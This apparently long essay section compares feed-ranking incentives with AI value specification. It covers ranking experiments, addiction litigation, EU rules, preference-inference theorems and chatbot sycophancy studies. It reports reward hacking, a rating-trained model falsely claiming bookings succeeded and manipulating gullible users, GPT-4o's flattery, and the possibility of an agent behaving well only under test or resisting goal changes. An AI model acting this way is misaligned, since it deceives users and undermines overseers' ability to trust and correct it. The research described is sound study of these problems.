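Outside researchers have tried to measure how much a service would lose by ranking differently. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X through a browser extension. They recruited 9,386 adults who used these sites on a computer and agreed to install it. When someone opened a feed, the extension sent the text of the first batch of posts to the researchers' server, which returned a new selection or order. The control group's feeds went through the same server unchanged, so that both groups had the same short delay. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 American presidential election.

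The researchers chose two of the rankings themselves and three through a competition. One moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Another did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives defied their stereotypes, and a fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. The fifth added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics.

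These are the average results for all five rankings together:

| Outcome | Change compared with ordinary feeds |
|---|---|
| Polarisation | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Quality of experiences on the sites | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Well-being | no significant change |
| Time on Facebook | 22 seconds a day less |
| Time on Reddit | 12 seconds a day less |
| Time on X | 19 seconds a day more |

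Polarisation here means how much better people feel about their own party than about the other one. The gap shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. In the United States it has grown by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, so the experiment reversed roughly two and a half years of growth. Participants felt warmer towards the other party but also cooler towards their own, and some people would not consider that an improvement.

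The fall in polarisation is also the least certain of the significant results. The researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance. If none of them had really changed, and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a chance of about 40% that at least one would pass the usual 5% test. However, all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and an earlier ten-day experiment on X found a similar effect of 2.1 points.

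Four of the five rankings appear to have increased the time people spent on X. This is surprising because if X's own ranking had kept people on the site for as long as possible, any change to it should have reduced their time there. Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume every platform has already reached the point where any further gain for society would cost it money. Vendrov and Nixon's argument assumed that companies don't pass up easy profits, but X may have passed some up. Or X may have been aiming at something else, such as time on phones or return visits. The researchers say they don't know why X differed from the other two sites.

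People spent more time on X, but their experiences there may not have improved. The study combined four questions about experiences: whether people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something they thought bad for the world. Across all three sites, the answers got slightly worse. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a Prosocial Ranking Challenge post announcing the results, offers two guesses as to why: the team hadn't tested the rankings on users and refined them first, and news about the other party may be "just kind of a downer".

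Some of the rankings seem to have reduced polarisation with less harm to users' experiences than others. Adding news reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations but worsened experiences by 0.068. Moving constructive posts up and insults down reduced polarisation by almost as much, 0.042, with no significant harm to experiences. The posts that defied stereotypes worsened experiences by 0.064 and did not significantly reduce polarisation. The experiment was too small to reliably distinguish the rankings' effects on polarisation, but it suggests that a designer should look for a better ranking before accepting that improving one outcome must worsen another.

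Where a trade-off remains, a loss of 0.038 standard deviations on one measure doesn't necessarily outweigh a gain of 0.027 on another, because the two measure different things. The effects also fall on different people, since polarisation affects everyone in the country and not just the user who has a bad experience. Participants in Milli and colleagues' study mostly preferred to see less from the other political side, so a service that gave people what they asked for might work against what these researchers were trying to achieve.

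The well-being questionnaire asked people whether they had felt cheerful, calm and active, had woken up rested, and had found their daily lives interesting. Reordering posts on someone's computer was very unlikely to have much effect on how they slept, particularly since most people do most of their scrolling on a phone. Many people also dropped out of the study. Just over half of the 17,095 who installed the extension kept it for a week, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. The researchers found no sign that people dropped out of some groups more than others.

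### Whether a rival would help

If people want a better feed, a competitor could offer one and take the users. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a well-meaning service suggests when this would work. Suppose instead that the service maximises engagement and can change only how moreish its items are. In the earlier example, it would raise *p* to 5/6, where each visit lasts ten items and is worth nothing to the user. If a rival offers visits worth 4, the first service has to match that or lose the user, so it can't raise *p* above 0.5, and its visits shrink to six items. If the two services keep improving on each other's offers, *p* falls towards zero and the user gets nearly the full 5.

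This requires her to know what a visit to each service will be worth. If she underestimates how long she will stay on the moreish feed, both feeds look equally good to her beforehand, and the rival gains nothing by being easier to leave. Being easier to leave may even hurt the rival, because she views ten items on the moreish feed and only five on the rival.

She must also be able to switch. TikTok's student users wanted a good deal of money to leave while everyone else stayed, so a somewhat better feed would probably not draw them to a rival that none of their friends used. Switching would be easier if people could change the ranking without leaving the network. Bluesky, a social network, allows this, and several members of the team behind the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are building open-source software with which Bluesky users could choose or create their own feeds. Recommenders would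 then compete for the same person without her having to leave her friends behind. She would still have to make the effort to choose a feed, and a company that makes such feeds would still need a way to earn money.

### Writing the user's interest into rules

A law can change what is profitable for services, but a law that requires them to act in their users' interest must either define that interest or work without a definition.

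*Long-Term User Value* (March 2025), from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a policy institute in Washington, is the most direct attempt at a definition. It asks for recommenders designed around "users' deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences" and refers to system 2, which makes its definition close to reflective preference. The definition deliberately lets each platform choose how to serve these preferences, but it sets strict standards for evidence of them. The best evidence is what users express through controls and settings. Where few people use these, a platform may rely on the accounts people follow, surveys, predictions from the surveys, or small groups of users who deliberate at length. Engagement isn't enough, because predictions must rest on wishes that users have expressed, "not ambiguous behaviors". This would seem to exclude return visits as well as clicks.

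So the definition specifies whose judgment counts and how a company may learn it, but not what people want. A general rule probably shouldn't go further, because people differ so much. But the definition favors people's reflective judgments, and philosophers haven't settled whether those should take priority. Under this definition, Arpaly's Emily would get a feed full of chemistry because her considered plan was to finish her chemistry doctorate.

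The Knight-Georgetown Institute also proposes that a platform is failing its users' long-term preferences when "meaningful numbers" of them regret their experiences or report losing self-control. An outside body could test this by survey without knowing what any user wants, but somebody would have to decide what number is meaningful. The test could also miss the students who would have paid to switch TikTok off for everyone, because they may reasonably not regret opening the app themselves.

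American courts have considered whether services harm their users. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a young woman sued over the services she had used since childhood. She testified that filters and recommended posts had made her worry more about her looks, and the court heard that as a teenager she had spent up to 16 hours a day on social media. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and Google's YouTube, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported. The damages came to $6 million.

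Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230, the American law that largely protects online services from liability for what their users post. It argued that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. A recommender makes that distinction hard to draw, because strangers make the videos but the company chooses which to show and whether the next one starts by itself. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, which held Meta and Google liable for designing their services to be addictive, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July, AP (2026) reported.

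A larger case ended in August, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, about a month of its 2025 revenue, to settle claims by 47 states. Meta also agreed to set a hard cap on children's daily time on Instagram and Facebook, send no push notifications during weekday school hours, and limit features such as like counts (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

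The jury decided that a design had harmed one person, and the settlement restricts particular features for children. Neither case required anyone to say what a good feed would contain, but both affect what is profitable. Once a child has reached the cap, Meta earns nothing by making the next video harder to resist.

The European Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), this proposal and another recent one, the KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The Digital Fairness Act is not yet law. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions, and that the rules would apply twelve months after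 the act entered into force. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

Article 17 of the proposal covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and some interactions with AI. Companies would mostly have to provide a way to switch them off. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that this leaves the work to users. She reports that the Commission considered having such features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it worried about disrupting business models and consumers' experience. In the Commission's public consultation, 58% of the respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design wanted these features to be opt-in. People who answer such consultations aren't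 typical, but Meta's experience supports her objection, since far more of its users had their like counts hidden when that was the default.

ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, criticises the definition instead. It points out that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder, and that "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also describe what people do with books and television. The second point is a good one, because we can't call an evening's use excessive without some idea of how much the person wanted. But a law could define excessive use without relying on a medical diagnosis. It could use the same standard as Allcott and colleagues, who compared people's use with what they would have chosen beforehand.

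According to 张, the Commission estimates that the whole act would save consumers €13.7 billion a year, including the value of lost time, against compliance costs of €678 million. To put a price on lost time, someone must first decide which minutes people would rather have spent elsewhere. Compliance costs are also separate from the advertising revenue a company loses when people leave earlier.

Europe's existing Digital Services Act may go further in regulating the feed itself. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that a short-video platform's addictive design broke that law. The features it listed included a highly personalised recommender, infinite scrolling, autoplay and push notifications.

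An off switch gives users another way to show what they want, and a company could learn from who uses it. Under Article 17, Ruth could turn off autoplay on her video site. Another baking video would then play only if she started it, but the site would still choose which video to put at the top of her page.

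## Why does the same difficulty arise in specifying human values for AI systems?

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act as people want. People who work on it face the same problem as Ruth's video site, but with systems that can do much more than rank videos. Nobody can write down everything that people care about, so many researchers have tried to get machines to learn it from what people do.

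### Learning goals from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for them, and gradually learns to behave in ways that score highly. The rule that assigns the scores is called a reward function, and a good one is hard to write. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes a program that learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by going round in circles collecting points, and never finished the race.

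In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches someone act and looks for a reward function that would explain their actions. If a driver always slows down near cyclists, the program infers that she cares about not hitting them. It can then pursue the same goal on roads she has never driven on, and perhaps drive better than she does. This is close to Samuelson's revealed preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that many recommenders rest on the similar assumption that people engage with whatever they find most rewarding.

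Since people make mistakes, researchers usually assume that someone's choices are good on average but a bit random:

probability of a choice ∝ e^(β × value of the choice)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β stands for how rational the person is. When β is zero they choose at random, and when it is very high they always choose what is best for them.

Suppose Ruth plays a baking video on nine evenings out of ten and a documentary on the tenth. The formula fits her viewing record equally well whether β is 1, 0.5 or −1, but each value implies different preferences. If β is 1, baking videos are worth about 2.2 units more to her than documentaries, because e^2.2 is about 9. If β is 0.5, they are worth about 4.4 units more. If β is −1, which would mean she tends to choose what she likes less, documentaries are worth about 2.2 units more.

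Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is completely general. They describe a person by two things: a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which represents how the person gets from wanting to acting, including all their biases. Here are three possible Ruths on an evening when she plays a baking video:

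| What she wants | How she chooses | What she plays |
|---|---|---|
| Baking | Always picks what she wants more | Baking |
| A documentary | Always picks what she wants less | Baking |
| Neither in particular | Presses play on baking out of habit | Baking |

The site should offer baking to the first Ruth and a documentary to the second, and it doesn't matter what it offers the third, but all three behave the same way. The theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the behaviour whatever the person wants. So we can't rule out any wish from behaviour alone.

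Watching Ruth in more situations wouldn't help, because the perfectly mistaken Ruth would get those wrong too. Asking her wouldn't help either, because answering is also behaviour, and she would give the wrong answer.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by taking the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory. A programmer can turn the sensible account of Ruth into the perfectly mistaken one by reversing both her wishes and her planner, which takes hardly any extra code. Some useless accounts are shorter than either, such as one in which Ruth wants to do exactly what she does and is perfect at it.

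An account that most people would accept has to include her actual biases, which are messy. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue from such cases that sensible accounts are long, but they don't prove it. The results on simplicity also assume a "reasonable" programming language.

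We can immediately dismiss the idea that Ruth always does the opposite of what she wants, but only because we already have beliefs about what people tend to want and what sensible behaviour looks like. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs "normative assumptions". They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must share many of these assumptions, and we could give some of them to a machine.

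Choosing between two explanations is harder when both are ordinary, as with the wanted and unwanted visits in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. People make different assumptions about which explanation is more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgments about rationality vary between cultures and individuals, and even within one person when the questions are reordered.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion by making the problem as easy as he could. He assumed unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to use these to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and considers it wide open. The table includes everything the person would say in any survey, so the difficulty can't be a lack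 of data.

He explains that more accurate prediction only leads to better imitation. A perfect model of a chess beginner plays like a beginner. Helping her win requires identifying which of her moves were mistakes, and the table doesn't label them. So the model of a person's errors "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". Similarly, a site that predicted Ruth's clicks perfectly could reproduce her evenings, but those predictions would not establish whether it should change them.

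Christiano thinks simple models of error work well enough for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He also suspects that cognitive scientists might eventually reply that the question wasn't well defined. Infante and colleagues said roughly the same about the search for a rational agent inside each shopper.

### Leaving things out

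Instead of trying to infer everything people want, researchers could write down the most important things. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens if a machine optimises such an incomplete list.

In their model, the world has several attributes that people value, but the machine's goal includes only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. One example is a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and quality.

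The table follows one possible path, with invented starting values:

| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | What the system maximises | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later still | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system does what its designers hoped, and the total rises to 20, the highest possible. After that, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh any further gains in revenue and quality, so the total falls even though the designers' own measure keeps rising.

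The loss here is modest because diversity and well-being fall only to zero. The theorem covers larger losses. If an attribute missing from the list can fall far enough, the total value ends up below any chosen level, whichever attributes are on the list.

The result requires that people always want more of each attribute, but that pushing the world far enough in any direction eventually becomes either impossible or not worth what people would give up for it. This happens, for example, when each attribute brings diminishing returns. The machine must also keep optimising the same list as far as it can. If the omitted attributes can't fall very far, or if somebody stops the machine in time, the theorem doesn't predict disaster.

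Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to build a machine that leaves everything not on its list unchanged, though it is hard to protect things nobody has listed. The other is to keep revising the list. In the example, revenue and quality are the right things to maximise at the start, because they are scarce and a little more of them is worth a lot. The designers should stop once all four attributes reach 5. YouTube and Facebook revised their measures in a roughly similar way in 2012 and 2018.

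For revision to work, the machine must change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it mustn't interfere with their attempts to change its goal. In the model, people can also see the state of every attribute, including those they left off the list. In reality, designers often leave out an attribute because they can't measure it, as with community well-being, so they may not notice when it starts to fall.

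A list can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a simple example, that even a small reward for something that is only a means to an end can make a system serve that end badly. Suppose a dating app is meant to create lasting couples, and its designers give it 100 points for each couple and 5 points for each day a user spends exchanging lively messages, because messages lead to couples. A user who finds a partner leaves the app for, say, a thousand days, so the app averages 0.1 points a day from the match. If she instead keeps exchanging messages and never finds a partner, it gets 5 points a day. The app therefore scores higher by keeping people single, even though its designers valued a couple twenty times as highly as a day of messages.

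### What to aim at

Even a machine that could learn or follow any goal would need someone to choose the goal. Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, compares six candidates:

| The AI does... | One difficulty |
|---|---|
| what the user instructs | King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and got exactly that |
| what the user intends | The user may be misinformed, or intend something harmful |
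| what the user's behaviour shows they prefer | People make choices that harm them, and those who have had little may learn to want little |
| what the user would want if informed and rational | An informed person may still want something harmful |
| what is in the user's interest | Stealing may be in the user's interest |
| what it morally ought to do, as the user or society sees it | People disagree about morality, and somebody has to choose |

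Feeds have tried several ways of specifying what people want. Ranking by engagement follows revealed preferences, and a "not interested" button is a simple kind of instruction. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for alignment, and uses clicks as its example.

Gabriel favours the last option, partly because it takes account of other people. An AI that served only its user's wishes would help a user who wanted to restrict how strangers live. He thinks researchers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair, rather than look for the one true morality and program it in. This changes the task from discovering what is good to finding a fair way of deciding, which seems more achievable, though people also disagree about what is fair.

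In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a more ambitious proposal, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, and were more the people they wished to be, and then act where those wishes agree. Vendrov and Nixon took their phrase "extrapolated volition" from this line of thought.

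The proposal has the same problems as full-information accounts of a person's good, and it also raises the question of how much billions of better-informed people would agree. If they agreed about very little, the AI would have little to do. Yudkowsky has since written that when he calls alignment extremely difficult, he means getting a powerful AI not to kill everyone, rather than achieving any such ideal.

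Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target. Like Infante and colleagues, they doubt that people always have a settled preference for a machine to find. They also point out that when people's preferences change because of a new way of life rather than new information, neither the old set nor the new one is clearly more correct.

They accept that a single score can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people know roughly how to trade quality against cost. For a general-purpose assistant that works with someone for years, they propose instead that it follow the standards of its role, as a good assistant would, and that everyone with a stake negotiate those standards.

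A librarian doesn't need a theory of Ruth's true preferences to know that she shouldn't lie about what is in a book, hide the exit or tell the neighbours what Ruth borrows. Designers could apply much of this to a feed without first deciding whether Ruth's preferences on Sunday or on Tuesday should take priority.

But librarians have had a long time to work out their standards, and people largely agree on what a library is for, though they don't agree on what a feed is for. Advertisers, video makers and users would all negotiate the standards for a feed, and they want different things. A good librarian also recommends books, and when Ruth asks for something to read tonight, the standard "recommend what suits the reader" leaves open the original question of what she wants. Standards for a role seem better at ruling out bad conduct than at choosing between two acceptable videos. Zhi-Xuan and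 colleagues say they offer a research agenda, not a decisive argument.

Others have tried to describe values more precisely. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines them as criteria that people use to make choices and that aren't merely means to something else. Researchers can ask about these criteria by having people describe choices they made. Ruth might say that she likes videos that leave her able to do something she couldn't do before. That would explain the bread, and by the same criterion a documentary on how to read old maps might suit her better than one on the Ottoman Empire. A criterion like this can cover videos she has never seen, which a record of her clicks does less well. But she could have several such criteria that conflict.

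*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that satisfying preferences is a poor test on its own, because an AI can also pass by teaching its user to want whatever the AI provides, much as Carroll and colleagues' simulated recommender did.

### Whether language models have solved it

Much of this work began before computers could hold a conversation. Language models can now discuss friendship or self-improvement in detail and usually understand what people mean, so some people conclude that specifying human values was never as hard as it looked.

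The idea is older than these models. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, the researcher pointed out that machines had learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters, though nobody could write down exactly how to do either. Perhaps they could learn human preferences the same way.

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that researchers at MIRI had expected two separate difficulties. One was to produce a function that could rate how good any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person. The other was to make an AI pursue what that function rates highly. GPT-4, OpenAI's language model at the time, could already give sensible answers about which outcomes were good and bad, so Barnett thought the first difficulty looked much smaller than the researchers had suggested. He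 did not claim that the second was solved.

In an old example of Yudkowsky's, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from it, and a genie throws her out of the building. The person didn't specify that she should survive unhurt. A language model can readily infer that the person didn't mean for her to be thrown out.

MIRI usually replies that its researchers always expected a powerful AI to understand human values, and that the hard part is making it care about them. A con artist, for example, may know exactly what his victim values without caring about it. Besides, people could always get an ordinary person's opinion by asking one, and this never made it safe to give a machine unlimited power.

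The two sides partly disagree about what MIRI's researchers said years ago, which matters little for the problem itself. A year later Barnett restated his point in a way that avoids most of that history. He wrote that language models usually do what users intend and don't follow instructions literally to an absurd extreme. This is stronger evidence than good answers to moral questions, because it concerns what the models do. But people can still supervise and correct these models, and good behaviour under those conditions doesn't show how a much more powerful system would behave.

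*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that a system can understand honesty without being honest, but argues that models which learn such concepts very early in training are more likely to end up with motives built from them. Evolution could not have made our ancestors care about passing on their genes in this way, because they had no concept of it. The argument seems plausible, though "more likely" leaves open how much more likely.

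Language models help with part of the problem for feeds, because they can distinguish a tutorial from a quarrel. Epstein and colleagues used one to label the values in people's posts. But the burning building is an easy case, because almost everyone agrees about it. Ruth's friends, who know her well and share her common sense, could still disagree about what she should watch on a Tuesday night. A model with an ordinary person's judgment would presumably be about as uncertain as her friends.

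The distinction between knowing and caring also applies to companies, as Mark Zuckerberg's remark about posts that people engage with but dislike suggests.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to the comparison in his comments on Vendrov and Nixon's essay. He saw the core of the alignment problem as an AI deliberately acting and planning in situations its designers never saw, which a recommender doesn't do. Vendrov and Nixon had hoped that work on feeds would also help with more advanced AI, but Shah thought that anyone who mainly cared about advanced AI should work on it directly.

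The reply was that a small but growing share of recommenders use reinforcement learning, and that these can carry out long and novel sequences of actions towards a goal. Shah doubted this, because he thought most reinforcement learning systems just repeat what has worked before, apart from a few very large projects such as AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go.

Shah seems to be right about the most worrying kind of planning. Carroll and colleagues' long-term recommender steered its simulated users, but it could only choose which item to show next. It couldn't mislead its engineers or stop them from changing its goal. An AI agent that understands its situation might behave well during tests because it expects people to alter it otherwise. Nothing in the history of feeds resembles that, so we would learn little about how to prevent it by succeeding with feeds.

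His objection is weaker against the other parts of the comparison. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about the person a machine observes, and it holds whether or not the machine makes plans. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result requires a system that optimises hard, but the system doesn't have to intend harm.

Their conditions also help show why the same mistake could matter much more with a powerful AI. In a feed, several things limit how far the omitted attributes can fall. Users who are miserable enough can leave, as they do when they go cold turkey in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. The company can also change the weights overnight, as X often does. An AI that managed a country's electricity or designed its medicines could do damage that restoring the old settings would not undo, and people who had never agreed to use it could not leave.

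These are differences of degree. The students who wanted TikTok switched off weren't very free to leave it, and people can't get back the evenings they regret spending online. Still, a company that is unsure about a new feed can test it by comparing the users who get it with a holdout group who don't. If one AI system made decisions for the whole world, no unaffected group would remain for comparison.

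## What happened when AI assistants were trained on users' approval?

Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude write answers instead of ranking posts, but their makers also need something measurable to optimise. One measure they have used is users' approval, so the assistants' behaviour depends partly on how much users like it.

### From ratings to answers

A language model first learns to predict text from a vast collection of writing. That doesn't yet make it a good assistant, so companies train it further. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company shows the model good answers written by people or by other models, then uses reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's own answers.

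One common reward signal comes from a preference model, a second model that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives each answer a score so that

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If three in four raters prefer a flattering answer to a frank one, the flattering answer should score about 1.1 higher. The formula is close to the one for Ruth's choices between baking videos and documentaries, and it also leaves out the reasons for the choice. Raters may have chosen the flattering answer because it was kinder, because it was more accurate, or because they didn't check it.

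Paid raters usually compare two answers, while users can press a thumbs-up button under a single answer to their own question. According to *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), companies are interested in training on this user feedback because it is free, fits their commercial aim of satisfying users, and could help them adapt the model to each person.

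A thumbs-up is better evidence than a click because it expresses approval. But it is closer to a click than to a considered judgment, because people press it in a second, usually before they have acted on the answer. A woman who asks how to confront her sister can rate the advice at once, but she won't know whether it was good until they meet. Users may also be unable to see what they are rating. If an assistant falsely says that it has booked a flight, the user has no reason to disapprove until they find out at the airport that there is no booking.

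Williams and colleagues trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. It learned to encourage bad habits in users who wanted encouragement, and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify them from their background and gave the others sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery often did not detect the change.

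This was an early result, and the researchers had chosen situations where they expected trouble. They also made the susceptible users easy to spot by having a language model invent people who seemed gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. So the experiment shows that ratings can teach a model to treat vulnerable people worse than others, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real users.

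### The GPT-4o update

Five months later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that pleased people more crudely. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had found these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably made the problem worse, but OpenAI didn't claim that they alone had caused it.

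Suppose a man asks whether to put his savings into a café, and the model could write a frank answer or an enthusiastic one. (The numbers are invented.)

| Answer | Main signal | Users' ratings | Total if ratings weigh 0.5 | Total if ratings weigh 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.10 | 1.70 |
| Enthusiastic | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.85 |

The enthusiastic answer wins once the weight on ratings passes 1, just as a heavier weight on replies put the election quarrel above the hiking photo. But a feed can only promote posts that somebody has already written, while training on ratings teaches the model to write new answers that please people more.

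Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests looked good, and in an A/B test the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery among its release checks, so it had to weigh the favourable results against a few people's impressions. It relied on the results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

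The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test had the same flaw as the short launch tests that favoured clickbait on Facebook. People may like each flattering answer and still not want an assistant that flatters them all the time. OpenAI found its mistake much faster than Facebook did, perhaps because absurd praise is easy to recognise. Milder flattery might have lasted much longer.

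OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It then promised to add tests for flattery, take hands-on testing more seriously, and hold back a model that behaved badly even if users in an A/B test liked it. The last promise matters most because it allows the company to overrule its users' ratings, which means someone at the company must decide what counts as behaving badly.

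### What flattery does to people

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models approved of what people had done or were planning to do.

| What the models responded to | Approval by humans | Average approval by models |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | about 87% |
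| 2,000 disputes in which a Reddit forum had blamed the writer | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts | – | 47% |

The paper's headline finding is that AI approved "49% more often than humans". Jason Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, points out that this must mean percentage points. On requests for advice, the most approving model reached 94%, which is 55 points above the human rate of about 39%. A 55% increase on the human rate would be only about 60%.

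These rates leave out answers that neither clearly approved nor disapproved. The typical model took a clear position on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice, though Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the other answers in different ways. The human figure for the Reddit disputes is zero because the researchers picked only disputes where the forum had blamed the writer. They also asked the models for only a verdict on these disputes (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint version), so the 51% doesn't show what a model would say in a conversation. They ran all the tests between March and August 2025, on models that are now old.

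The researchers then tested how approval affects people. In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 American adults each discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other half got one instructed to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

People who had talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. In an exploratory analysis of letters to the other person, 50% of participants who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

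Without a neutral chatbot, we can't tell how much of the difference came from approval making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them sorry. Some participants may also have been right in their quarrels, and so no worse off for not apologizing. The other two experiments partly deal with the second problem. Their 1,605 participants imagined themselves in disputes where the Reddit forum had blamed the person they were playing, and the effects were larger.

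The preference for flattery was also fairly modest. People rated the approving chatbot's answers less than half a point higher on a seven-point scale, even though the other chatbot condemned them. Many people apparently see some value in criticism even when they don't enjoy it.

A later experiment by Hall and Hart also included an ordinary chatbot. Jason Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, reports that 438 people each discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its usual settings. People liked the agreeing chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more thoughtful replies. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the agreeing one.

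People's preferences also shift with the wording of the question, as they did with Khambatta and colleagues' news articles. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), users who gave only their immediate preference chose a model's original answers over those of a retrained version. When the researchers asked them to take self-discovery into account, they chose the retrained version more often, though not significantly more than half the time. A thumbs-up therefore records a user's answer to only one of the questions a company could ask.

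These effects all come from short encounters, but people may use an assistant for years. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), whose title gives its main finding, followed people for three weeks. It randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI were asked to have twelve conversations about personal problems, and 84% completed them all. If talking to friends becomes less satisfying by comparison, people may return to the assistant more often, and a company would record this as success.

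### Ratings before and after regret

Experiments can show what flattery does, but not how often assistants lead people astray in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones that could lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment. The last two kinds are close to a departure from reflective preferences.

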